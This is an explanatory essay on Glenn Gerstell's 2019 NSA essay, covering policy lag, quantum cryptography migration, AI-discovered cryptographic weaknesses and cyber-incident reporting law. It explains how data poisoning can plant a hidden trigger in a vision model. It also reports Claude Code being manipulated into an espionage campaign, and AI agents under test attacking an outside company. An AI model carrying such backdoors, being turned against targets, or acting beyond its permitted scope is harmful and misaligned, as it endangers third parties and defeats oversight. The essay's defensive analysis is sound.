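# Glenn Gerstell's 2019 New York Times essay on government and the digital revolution

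## What Gerstell argued, and from what position

*I Work for N.S.A. We Cannot Afford to Lose the Digital Revolution* is an opinion essay of about 6,000 words, published by The New York Times on 10 September 2019. Glenn Gerstell wrote it while he was general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. He argues that digital technology is changing faster than government can adapt, and that the American security agencies have only a short time to prepare for the consequences.

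### The author and the speeches of 2018

Gerstell spent nearly 40 years at the law firm Milbank, 18 of them as managing partner of its Washington office, before being sworn in as the NSA's general counsel in August 2015 (NSA, 2015). The Daily Beast, in a report summarised in IAPP's *Gerstell Appointed as NSA's General Counsel*, found "no deep experience" of intelligence matters in his résumé, though its sources expected that running a large firm would prepare him to run a large legal office. He retired from the agency on 31 January 2020, according to an interview in ACC Docket's *What Does it Take to Lead NSA's Legal Team?*, and became a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

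The general counsel is the NSA's chief legal officer. The Center for Presidential Transition's *General Counsel, National Security Agency* lists the job's duties, which include interpreting statutes and presidential directives, having the final say on the agency's legal questions, testifying to Congress and acting as the agency's "public legal face". The general counsel also oversees the lawyers who review or approve clandestine operations (The Record, 2026). A seat on the director's leadership team gives the general counsel a wide view of the agency, but none of the listed duties covers budgets or technical programmes. Gerstell was writing about his own work when he discussed how law and agencies cope with new technology, but he was relying on other people's expertise, to which he had good access, when he discussed quantum computers and hypersonic missiles.

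Gerstell had already applied much of the essay's reasoning to privacy in 2018. In a speech on 23 May, which the legal site Lawfare printed as *NSA General Counsel Glenn Gerstell Remarks to Georgetown Cybersecurity Law Institute* (2018), he said that American law had fallen behind connected technology. He contrasted this with cars, electricity and radio, where society had sorted out the main questions within a few decades. In his 1 November address to the American Bar Association, *Speech of NSA General Counsel Glenn Gerstell to 2018 ABA National Security Law Conference* (2018), he used the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", said that companies may now affect Americans' privacy more than government does, and expressed a fear of missed turning points. Some twenty years earlier, hackers had told the Senate that the country's computers and networks were dangerously insecure, and by Gerstell's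 account the nation took decades to appreciate the threat.

The November speech gives a better worked example of law falling behind than any in the essay. In 1986 Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act to update privacy law. Under the Act, investigators need a search warrant to obtain the content of a message stored for less than 180 days. For an older message, they need only a court order showing relevance to an investigation. The distinction made sense when email services rarely kept anything beyond six months, because a message that survived that long looked like an ordinary business record. Storage has since become cheap and people keep the messages they care about most, so older messages now arguably deserve the stronger protection.

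In 2019, Gerstell shifted the subject from privacy law to the security agencies themselves. He conceded that others had discussed each trend at length, but said that few had considered how the trends together would affect those agencies.

### The argument

The essay opens in the NSA's operations centre, a windowless room that military and intelligence officers had staffed around the clock for 46 years. If North Korea fired a ballistic missile at Los Angeles, people keeping watch nearby might have half an hour or more between detection and impact, which in theory is enough time for the military to try to shoot it down. They would have no warning of a cyberattack on a power grid, which they can detect only once it is happening. They would have seconds, or minutes at best, to respond to a hypersonic cruise missile.

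That contrast concerns the warning time before a single attack. The rest of the essay concerns a much longer interval, between a technology's spread and the arrival of laws, norms and agencies able to deal with it. This interval can be called "policy lag", though Gerstell doesn't use the term. Legal scholars call it the "pacing problem".

Gerstell argued that railways, electricity, radio, television, cars and aeroplanes each took several decades to become part of everyday life, which gave society time to work out rules and divide responsibilities between government and business. Digital products become ubiquitous in a few years. In 2019 YouTube was 14 years old and the iPhone 12. Facial recognition had become useful within "a handful of years", and the response was a confused mixture of lawsuits and statutes. He concluded that society has less and less time to settle rules, while the agencies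 also face a flood of data that they can handle only with very large investments.

Gerstell argues that the digital revolution is a trend, with "no specific forcing event" to make a democracy spend more. He thinks history suggests that countries notice this kind of underinvestment only after a crisis. That delay is barely tolerable for decaying roads and bridges, since a country with enough money can catch up later. But catching up may not be possible when technology is moving fast and security is at stake.

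He names four implications for policymakers:

1. Technology will change on a scale and at a pace that outstrip the country's ability to adapt.
2. Cyberconflict will be constant, and will reach businesses and individuals as well as states.
3. Data will put so much economic and political power into private hands that the relationship between government and companies will change fundamentally, at least in the West.
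4. Digital deception may damage the legitimacy, and so the stability, of government and other institutions.

Gerstell concludes that the agencies must accept what is coming and change quickly, while still dealing with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He also concludes that the country must redefine the relationship between government and companies, with the agencies helping to shape it and the companies taking on more of the burden.

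Gerstell is careful not to claim too much, calling the essay "more of a sketch than a finished painting". Near the end he lists some measures the country could consider, including a duty on companies to notify the government of cyber incidents, but says he is not advocating any of them. Both 2018 speeches contain much the same disclaimer. This caution is understandable in a serving official, but it means the essay offers a diagnosis to test and hardly any proposals.

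### Does fast adoption show that government cannot adapt?

Gerstell's diagnosis relies on a comparison between the car and Facebook. He counts about seventy years from the first useful cars in the late 19th century to the late 1960s, when safety features became "truly significant and mandatory". Facebook had been prominent for only about a dozen years when Americans were arguing over how to regulate hateful posts and election lies from abroad.

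Gerstell measures the car's history up to the arrival of strict rules, but Facebook's only up to the start of the argument about rules. In May 2018, he had used the car to make nearly the opposite point, that governments had already begun to regulate how people drove, built and inspected cars by the time most families could afford one. Both accounts can be true, since rules of the road came long before serious crash protection. But the 2019 account is a problem for the essay's argument, because if government took seventy years to require proper safety features in a product that spread slowly, something other than rapid adoption caused the delay.

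The premise that technologies now spread faster has much stronger support. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimated the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, for 31 technologies across 139 countries. They fitted a curve to each country's use of each technology over time and inferred this lag from how late the curve begins. The average lag was 39 years for cars and 51 for the telephone, compared with 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Worldwide, a technology invented a century later than another arrives in about a third of the time. In advanced economies, which are a fairer comparison for the United States, their estimates imply about half the time.

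Generative AI has continued the trend since Gerstell wrote. It had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. Surveys in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by late 2024, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. By May 2026, self-reported adoption had reached 62%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, though only a quarter of users reported using it every day.

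Gerstell was writing about when technologies become ubiquitous, whereas adoption lags measure when they arrive. The acceleration is also uneven. Fink and colleagues put the lag at 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power. WIPO attributes much of the difference between technologies to infrastructure. A chatbot uses the existing internet, while an electric car needs charging stations. Several of the essay's security worries, including hypersonic missiles, involve hardware that is hard to build, and the speed at which consumers took up Facebook is not much of a guide to how quickly such hardware will spread.

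Government can also affect how fast a technology spreads when it requires approval first. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) traces part of the worry that technology outpaces government to technological determinism, the belief that technology acts on society from outside. Genetically modified crops lend this objection some support. They take 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval, by WIPO's figures. Modified cotton reached 80% of cropland in about ten years in the United States but in five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals. Facebook needed no such approval, which reflected policy as much as the nature of software. In May 2018, Gerstell had himself raised the possibility of reviewing connected products before sale, as new drugs are, but he does not mention the idea in the essay.

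The historical record on whether law can adapt to new technology is fairly encouraging. Khan (2004), in *Technological Innovations and Endogenous Changes in U.S. Legal Institutions, 1790-1920*, studied how American law responded to inventions including steamboats, railways, the telegraph and cars. Judges at first relied on analogies with older cases. Larger changes followed, including more regulation by officials and a shift in the balance between state and federal policy. Khan found "a remarkable degree of flexibility". But the institutions had decades to change, so this does not settle what happens when they have five years.

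Kaal (2016), in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, described the pacing problem as a combination of faster innovation and slower rulemaking by state and federal agencies. Gerstell dwells on the faster innovation. To the extent that slower rulemaking is to blame, government is partly responsible for the lag, and Congress could shorten it.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also thinks that procedure has slowed rulemaking, but concludes that the law should not try to keep up with technology in the first place, which Gerstell would resist. Dickinson argues that legislators who hurry have to guess how an invention will develop, and that the rules they write tend to protect dominant companies. On this view, the old general law of fraud, injury and contract can already handle most new technology. Gerstell had partly agreed in both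 2018 speeches, where he said that the principles of tort law, which governs compensation for harm, carry over well to new facts. He said that privacy rulings under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on government searches, do not, because judges have tied them to the particular device in the case. The disagreement is therefore over fields where no general principle is available, and national security looks like one of them. Dickinson's test cases include defamation and consumer deception, where a court can order a remedy afterwards, but a lawsuit is not much use against a foreign state that has switched off a power grid.

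Waiting to regulate can also be sensible. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* points out that a technology's risks emerge only once it has a fair number of users, so regulators who move early may regulate badly, or regulate something that fizzles out. This probably supports Gerstell's argument more than it weakens it. Officials could learn from early users when a technology took thirty years to spread, but if it spreads in a few months, nearly everyone has the product before officials can start learning about its risks.

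All this supports the claim that governments have "less time" much better than the claim that they "cannot adapt". The essay itself contains a counterexample to the second claim. Gerstell writes that the intelligence agencies reoriented themselves "relatively quickly and effectively" after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though the attacks forced them to. His pessimism therefore depends on the political premise that democracies do not pay for preparation until something has gone wrong. The essay gives little evidence for this premise, and his best illustration of it, the hackers' neglected testimony to the Senate, is in the earlier speech. The premise would also hold for slow technologies, although neglect does more harm when technology changes quickly.

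### The fourth implication: trust

Gerstell's last implication, which he introduces with "perhaps most ominously," is damage to legitimacy, though he gives it only four paragraphs. He argues that the internet lets anyone address everyone. Where people share no accepted authority, such as a trusted government or an edited news source, lies spread almost unchecked, and foreign adversaries can exploit a democracy's freedoms to interfere with its institutions. A country could not protect itself by controlling its own citizens, because information crosses borders.

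He regards that much as common knowledge. He then asks how it affects agencies with a security mission. These agencies depend on public trust and support, and general doubt will make it harder for them to obtain resources and eventually to do their job at all. Doubt also weakens alliances, which rest on trust between governments, just when cross-border attacks make cooperation more necessary.

This is why he thinks the loss of trust makes the other three problems harder to handle. He does not spell out every link, but they are easy to infer. Voters who believe nothing officials say are unlikely to fund a large programme of preparation. They may not believe the government when it names the state behind a cyberattack, and they will be wary of any arrangement for companies to pass data to the NSA. In the essay's last sentence, he writes that the response requires "concerted national political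 will", which the digital revolution may itself make harder to muster.

The mechanism is plausible, but Gerstell offers no measure of how much trust the agencies have lost or how much of the loss is due to deception. The essay also never mentions Edward Snowden, whose disclosures about what the NSA was really doing are an obvious rival cause of the lost trust. CyberScoop's *The National Security Agency's general counsel is leaving his position* recalled that Gerstell joined the agency two years after Snowden, a former contractor, revealed its bulk collection of Americans' call records. Gerstell's reply, given to ACC Docket after he left office, is that the NSA has an "extraordinary culture of compliance", with oversight by a special court, Congress and its own lawyers. Even if that is right, outsiders can see little of it, and protecting the public from online lies would not make it more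 visible.

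## Preparing the agencies for AI and quantum computing

Gerstell wants the security agencies to master new technologies themselves and to understand how rivals will use them. He worries more about understanding rivals. American intelligence spent decades studying Russian and Chinese weapons and doctrine, and he thinks it would take many years, even in the best case, to know as much about those countries' AI or quantum computing. The agencies have little experience combining intelligence analysis with deep scientific expertise. He expects the combined national effort to "dwarf the effort to put a man on the moon".

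### AI and the flood of data

Gerstell's first argument for AI is that connected devices and 5G networks will produce more data than the agencies can make sense of with their present methods. He thinks money alone won't solve this, but machine learning could pick out the data that matters.

Gerstell expects norms for AI to be even harder to settle than those for electronic surveillance, which Americans had fought over for decades under the Fourth Amendment. Surveillance law mostly concerns what the government may collect, whereas AI, he writes, will play a part in decisions about almost every aspect of personal, professional and commercial life.

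Throughout the essay, Gerstell treats AI as a tool that people use, misuse or fail to understand. He does not consider AI systems that work against their own operators. The technical weakness that worries him is data poisoning, in which an adversary feeds an AI system false information to corrupt it.

A machine-learning system learns from examples which patterns go with which answers, so anyone who can alter the examples can alter the answers. Suppose an agency trains a system to find missile launchers in satellite photographs, and an adversary adds training pictures of launchers with an unusual stripe, labelled "lorry". The system learns that the stripe means a lorry. It still passes the agency's tests, because the test photographs contain no stripes, and it fails only once the adversary paints stripes on real launchers. A cruder attacker could add enough false labels to make the system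 unreliable in general, but the agency would be more likely to notice.

Gerstell's example is a driverless car that ignores a stop sign. Poisoned training data could cause that, but so could a few stickers on the sign, which can fool even a properly trained system. An agency guards against poisoning by checking where its training data came from, and against stickers by testing the finished system on altered signs. Checking the data is especially hard for an intelligence agency, because much of it comes from people under surveillance, who may guess that they are being monitored and could supply false data.

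Gerstell asks, without answering, whether autonomous weapons might make leaders readier to go to war because they could sacrifice machines instead of soldiers, or whether machines might fight each other at some new level of conflict short of full-scale war. The first worry assumes that the prospect of casualties is a large part of what restrains leaders now, but fear of retaliation and defeat also restrains them, and robots remove neither. He says the agencies need people who understand how rivals will control such weapons, so that the United States can defend itself against them.

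### What a quantum computer would break

Two computers that have never been in contact, such as a shopper's and a bank's, have to agree on a secret key before they can encrypt anything. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common methods, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who recovered the two primes could work out the private key, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them when the numbers are as large as those in use.

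In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His method turns the problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2 to the power of two is 4. The numbers on either side of that result, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With bigger numbers, the neighbours usually only share a factor with the target, and a quick calculation finds it. Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another.

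An ordinary computer fails on a number hundreds of digits long because the pattern takes far too long to repeat. A quantum computer can combine a huge range of steps and make them interfere like waves, so that the wrong repeat lengths mostly cancel out. A measurement then gives strong clues to the right one. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main type in use.

The ciphers that encrypt the message itself, once both sides hold the key, are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) lists one of them, AES-256, among the quantum-resistant methods for the most sensitive US systems. If the two sides agreed their AES key by a breakable method, an attacker who recovers the key can still read everything that follows. But a quantum computer would be of little use against people who had exchanged keys in person,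 so Gerstell goes too far when he writes of a country decrypting the "entire digital existence" of an adversary.

Gerstell thought it more likely than not that China or the United States would build a working quantum computer before the middle of the century. He compared the winner to the only nuclear power of the early postwar years, but said the comparison understated the advantage, since a nuclear monopoly was hard to use. A government that can read its rivals' messages can do so every day, and the rivals will keep trusting the broken encryption until they find out. A secret lead of several years would therefore be very valuable, whereas a public success would prompt everyone to change their systems. Even with a secret lead, the winner would risk revealing how it knew each time it acted on what it had read.

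The winner could also read old messages. An intelligence service can record encrypted traffic today, including the exchange in which two computers agree on a key, and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Better encryption later won't protect messages already recorded. The NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

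### When migration has to start

Because of those stored messages, a government has to finish changing its encryption well before the machine is built. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years migration will take, and z the number of years until a code-breaking machine exists. The last message under the old encryption is sent in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If x + y > z, the machine will exist while that message must still be secret, so migration is already late.

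The essay supplies enough to try this for 2019. The middle of the century was 31 years away, so z = 31 at the outside. Gerstell called migration "a decades-long endeavor", which on one reading means y = 20. He gives no period of secrecy, but 15 years is a plausible assumption for sensitive government messages. Then:

x + y = 15 + 20 = 35 > 31

If the migration to quantum-resistant encryption started in 2019, it would finish in 2039, four years too late. Messages had to stay secret for 15 years, so a quantum computer built in 2050 could read any message sent with the old encryption after 2035 while it still needed protection.

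The answer depends heavily on the guesses. If migration took only ten years, there would be six years to spare. China had announced a goal of building a high-performing quantum computer by 2030, and Gerstell thought such a machine should be able to break codes. If it arrived on that date, z would be 11 and migration would be 24 years late. The inequality is more useful for showing that officials with long-lived secrets need to act before they know whether anyone will build the machine.

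### Standards and deadlines

In 2019, Gerstell described the switch to quantum-resistant encryption as "theoretical and thus uncertain". The switch became a practical matter on 13 August 2024, when NIST (2024), the civilian agency that sets US encryption standards, released its first three finished standards for post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. One of the standards, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a key. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software.

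The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, then set deadlines for the most important civilian federal systems. Two days later the White House budget director, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gave agencies a timetable that also covers the other civilian systems. Neither document applies to national security systems, which include classified networks and weapons. The NSA sets the deadlines for those systems, and Stern's presentation lists the dates.

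| Systems | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National security systems | New purchases must be quantum-resistant | 2027 |
| National security systems | All equipment must be capable of it | 2030 |
| National security systems | All systems must be quantum-resistant | 2031 |
| Most important civilian federal systems | New methods for agreeing keys | End of 2030 |
| Most important civilian federal systems | New digital signatures | End of 2031 |
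| Other civilian federal systems | Full migration | 2035 |

A network remains open to attack until its last few devices have changed. By Stern's figures, once 99% of devices have changed, about 98% of communications are safe, because both ends of a conversation need the new encryption (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98). Protection against impersonation does not improve gradually like this, because an attacker who can forge one old device's credentials can pose as that device to every other machine on the network.

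This history counts against Gerstell's premise that democracies prepare only after a crisis. Vought describes a ten-year process of developing and testing the standards, and NIST released the first of them before anyone was known to have a machine that could break the old ones. Gerstell's guess about duration has held up better. According to Stern, the NSA's policy for national security systems first addressed the quantum threat in 2016. The last civilian deadline is 2035, 19 years later.

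Whether that is soon enough depends on z, the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists, and official estimates are vague. Vought writes that no such computer is known to exist but that progress may yield one "in the coming decade", and he gives no probability. If it takes the full decade from June 2026, z = 10. The most important civilian systems have about four and a half years to change how they agree on encryption keys, so the schedule would protect secrets that last up to five and a half years. For secrets that must last 15 years, it would be nine and a half years late. The remaining systems have until 2035, about six months before the decade ends. Signatures can wait a little longer, because a forger needs a working quantum computer and gains nothing from stored traffic.

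### The discoveries of 2026

Gerstell treated AI and quantum computing as separate problems. In 2026, AI began to find weaknesses in encryption, including some meant to withstand quantum computers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no system in use was affected.

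The results Anthropic published on 30 November came closer to the official standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain problems about finding points in such a grid appear to be very hard, even for quantum computers. NIST's versions use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient, but Anthropic's new quantum algorithm exploits that structure. The time the attack needs grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is one measure of the lattice's size. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had believed possible.

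The attack does not threaten the standards at their present size. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, saw the work about two weeks before publication. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need less computation, but they too are far out of reach. The result has little practical effect partly because the attack's advantage appears as n grows, while the standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components.

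CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but can't yet say whether improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. It still advises organisations to keep migrating, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace one method quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient. The NSA already follows the first recommendation by requiring the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. But both rely on structured lattices, so the agency would be exposed if that whole family weakened. SLH-DSA uses different mathematics, but it is a fallback only for signatures.

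Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a separate, vaguer warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, NSA (2026) advised the owners of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. According to Matishak and Martin, the agency told them to remove several methods not currently approved for such systems, and suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap where they could not yet upgrade. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

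The next day, NIST (2026) said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, starting with high-risk and critical systems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) pointed out that this confidence seems to concern the published lattice work and does not address the undisclosed findings. Soghoian also says that NIST plans to bring forward the dates for retiring older encryption. NIST had published its transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026), only in October, and the episode illustrates Gerstell's concern that official plans would struggle to keep pace.

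In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies have brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is much faster than the government's timetable, though a technology company has fewer old systems to replace than the Pentagon.

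None of these statements names the affected methods. According to Soghoian, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, suspects there is an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. This is an informed guess based on the list of methods in the NSA's guidance. If he is right, forecasts about quantum computers are the wrong basis for estimating z, at least for messages that relied on those curves, and its true value could be much smaller.

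In 2019, Gerstell listed cryptography among the fields where the government was still ahead of private companies. The disclosures don't prove that it has lost that lead, since the NSA may already have known of the weaknesses, and outsiders can't check. But Gerstell expected a secret ability to break codes to come from a state with a quantum computer, and it now looks like a company could come across one while testing an AI model.

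### Organisation, staff and money

The agencies' own adaptation is harder to judge from outside. In September 2026 the Washington Post reported that the NSA was creating five new organisations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence, each under a "mission director". In *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, Otto (2026) reported that Paul Nakasone, who led the agency from 2018 to 2024, called the change "probably necessary" but said that the outcome would depend on how the agency carried it out. Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the agency should reorganise around AI. The new structure closely matches Gerstell's priorities, but it came seven years after he called for change "in short order", and finding experts to staff the new organisations is harder than creating them.

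Gerstell doubted that the agencies could find those experts. Many of their specialists on Russia and China had joined under President Reagan and were close to retirement, while younger engineers believed they could change the world from a private company. The problem seems to remain. According to Nakasone, the average age in the government's national security workforce is 47, half of the staff are over 50, only 10% are under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately.

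These numbers cover far more than the NSA. They include ages but not skills, so they can't be used to determine whether the agencies have hired more mathematicians and engineers since 2019. A workforce of that age may have a great deal of experience, but the low share of people under 30 is still a bad sign in fields as new as machine learning.

A second executive order of June 2026 calls for special pay rates to recruit quantum specialists and for a network of training institutes, according to Quantum Computing Report. But Otto also cites a report that federal cybersecurity staff could face significant pay cuts.

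Gerstell wrote that the "roughly $60 billion" a year spent on the intelligence community might have to rise significantly. His figure matches the National Intelligence Program, which funds the intelligence agencies' national work but not a separate military programme. Its budget grew from $60.2 billion in fiscal 2019 to $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024. This was a 27% increase, but only about 4% after inflation. That falls short of the significant rise Gerstell had in mind, although the 2024 figure predates the new encryption deadlines and the NSA's restructuring. The government publishes only the total, so an agency could have moved a great deal of money into AI or quantum research without the public knowing.

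## Defending against constant cyberattack

Stronger encryption protects messages but doesn't stop most intruders, who steal a password, exploit a software flaw or trick an employee. Gerstell expected such attacks to become constant and to reach "every aspect of our daily and commercial lives", because medical implants, driverless cars and food-safety systems would connect to the internet.

In 2019 Gerstell counted "40-odd" states with offensive cyber tools, and predicted that this number would seem small once every state and common criminals had sophisticated ones. Sanctions, prosecutions and counterattacks short of war had not stopped the attacks, and he expected the problem to get worse before it got better. He thought improvement would come mainly from greater resilience and stronger defences, which might take a decade to achieve in full. Until then, people would have to live with hacking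 as a persistent danger that could not be eliminated.

### Deterrence below the threshold of war

Deterrence works when an attacker expects to lose more from punishment than to gain from the attack. Suppose a theft would bring in $10 million and has an even chance of success, for an expected gain of $5 million. If the victim has a one in five chance of identifying and punishing the thief, the punishment must cost the thief more than $25 million to deter the theft (0.2 × 25 = 5). A war would cost the thief's government far more than that, but nobody believes a country would go to war over $10 million. That leaves sanctions, indictments and cyber counterattacks, which many attackers can bear.

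Most states keep their attacks below the level of physical damage or injury. Gerstell lists theft, espionage, election interference and planting malware for use in a later war. Each attack is too small to justify armed retaliation, even if the combined harm is large.

Gerstell gives the example of North Korea, which seems able to hack with "relative impunity". An armed response is unlikely, partly because the prospect of unacceptable retaliation deters Western governments. Milder penalties also have little effect, because North Korea was already under heavy sanctions and its economy offers few networks worth attacking in return.

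Gerstell then imagines a dozen or more countries, terrorist groups or criminal gangs in the same position. The comparison is less convincing for gangs, which can't threaten Seoul with artillery as North Korea can. Gangs are hard to deter largely because some governments shelter them, and police can arrest members who leave those countries.

Better defences reduce the attacker's expected gain instead of raising the penalty. If they cut the thief's chance of success from 50% to 10%, the expected gain falls to $1 million, and a penalty of just over $5 million is enough to deter the theft. Backups and spare systems also limit the harm from attacks that succeed. Neither measure requires the victim to know who attacked or to risk a war. But thousands of separate organisations have to do the work, and Gerstell offers no measure of when they would have done enough. He also concedes that threats of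 retaliation play a key role, at least against states.

One of Gerstell's more specific predictions was that the division between defending networks and vetting suppliers would disappear. The SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, supports this prediction. Russian spies had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, so even customers with good firewalls installed it when they updated.

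### How far the capability has spread

Criminals were able to do serious damage soon after the essay appeared. In May 2021 a gang attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the company shut down a major fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days. But gangs were already disrupting American cities in 2019, so Gerstell was partly describing an existing trend. His prediction about every state is harder to check, because governments rarely announce their offensive tools.

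Since 2025, AI has reduced the amount of skilled labour an attack needs. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation the company had detected in mid-September. The attackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, into attacking about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, from scouting targets to assembling the stolen data, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Only some of the intrusions succeeded, as The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported. Anthropic banned the accounts and attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

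The 80 to 90% figure measures the share of the work that the AI did, not how often it succeeded. If human labour limits how many operations a team can run, handing 80% of it to AI would allow five times as many, and 90% would allow ten times as many. The campaign shows that a commercial product can do most of the labour, and smaller states and gangs can get commercial products too. It does not show that new attackers have joined in, because China was surely already among Gerstell's 40-odd states. Anthropic could at least see this campaign and cut it off, but it could not see a group running another developer's model on the group's own computers.

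In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. Finding flaws this way could help bring about the stronger defences Gerstell hoped for, if software makers write fixes, and customers install them, before attackers find the same flaws. Hospitals and factories will probably gain least, because they often run equipment too old to receive fixes.

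The security company CrowdStrike measures how long intruders take to move from the first computer they enter to another on the same network. That time fell from hours in 2018 to an average of 29 minutes in 2025. The figure covers only intruders who have already got in, so it indicates how quickly defenders must react, but not how many attacks occur or how many fail at the outset. It is also weak evidence about the effect of AI, since stolen passwords could account for much of the fall. Still, 29 minutes is about the warning time Gerstell gave for a North Korean missile aimed at Los Angeles, and few companies have anything like the NSA's operations centre to respond that quickly.

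In July 2026 AI agents under test attacked an outside company, a kind of attacker that the essay did not foresee.

Gerstell expected things to get worse before they got better, and that has held up well. The decade he gave for building better defences runs until 2029, so it is too early to say he was wrong about them. But attackers are improving too. In 2025, Anthropic cited tests in which AI's cyber capabilities had doubled in six months.

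### Seven years towards a reporting duty

Gerstell thought that identifying attackers would require companies to be more open about breaches. He floated a reporting duty, and its progress is an example of policy lag with specific dates.

| Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Gerstell's essay mentions a reporting duty | 10 September 2019 | – |
| The president signs a reporting law, which will bind companies only once CISA issues a final rule | 15 March 2022 | 30 |
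| CISA publishes proposed rules | 4 April 2024 | 25 |
| CISA sends the final rule to the White House for review | 1 October 2026 | 30 |

The total lag is about seven years. The essay is only the starting date for this count, and there is no evidence that it influenced Congress. Counting from the hackers' Senate testimony in the 1990s would make the lag far longer.

The rule was still awaiting approval on 10 November 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, and its publication had not been announced by 5 December. White House review can take up to 90 days, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. That period would end on 30 December. Companies may then get more time. Jaikaran (2024), in *CIRCIA*, expected CISA to delay the start so that Congress could review the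 rule. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though everyone else may do so voluntarily.

### What companies would have to report

The law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), covers organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and finance. They would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

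If a hospital notices odd network traffic on Monday but doesn't conclude until noon on Tuesday that intruders have disabled its patient records, it must report the attack by noon on Friday. If it pays a ransom at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, it must either report the payment by 3 p.m. on Thursday or send a joint report on the attack and the payment by the Friday deadline. The deadline for payments may be shorter because a payment has an exact time and needs no investigation.

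In the proposed version, Jaikaran explains, an incident counts if it seriously compromises an organisation's systems or data, endangers the safety of its physical equipment, disrupts its business, or exposes its data through a supplier. If an organisation failed to report, CISA could demand information, then issue a subpoena, and finally ask the Justice Department to sue. In return, regulators could not use a report's contents against the company that sent it, and the public could not obtain the report under freedom-of-information law.

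Because intruders spread in 29 minutes, a report sent three days later will rarely save the organisation that sends it. It mainly helps other organisations, since CISA could match reports from several victims, recognise a campaign and warn the next targets. Before the law, no agency could see all the attacks on critical infrastructure, and CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) cites this gap as a reason for the new reporting duty.

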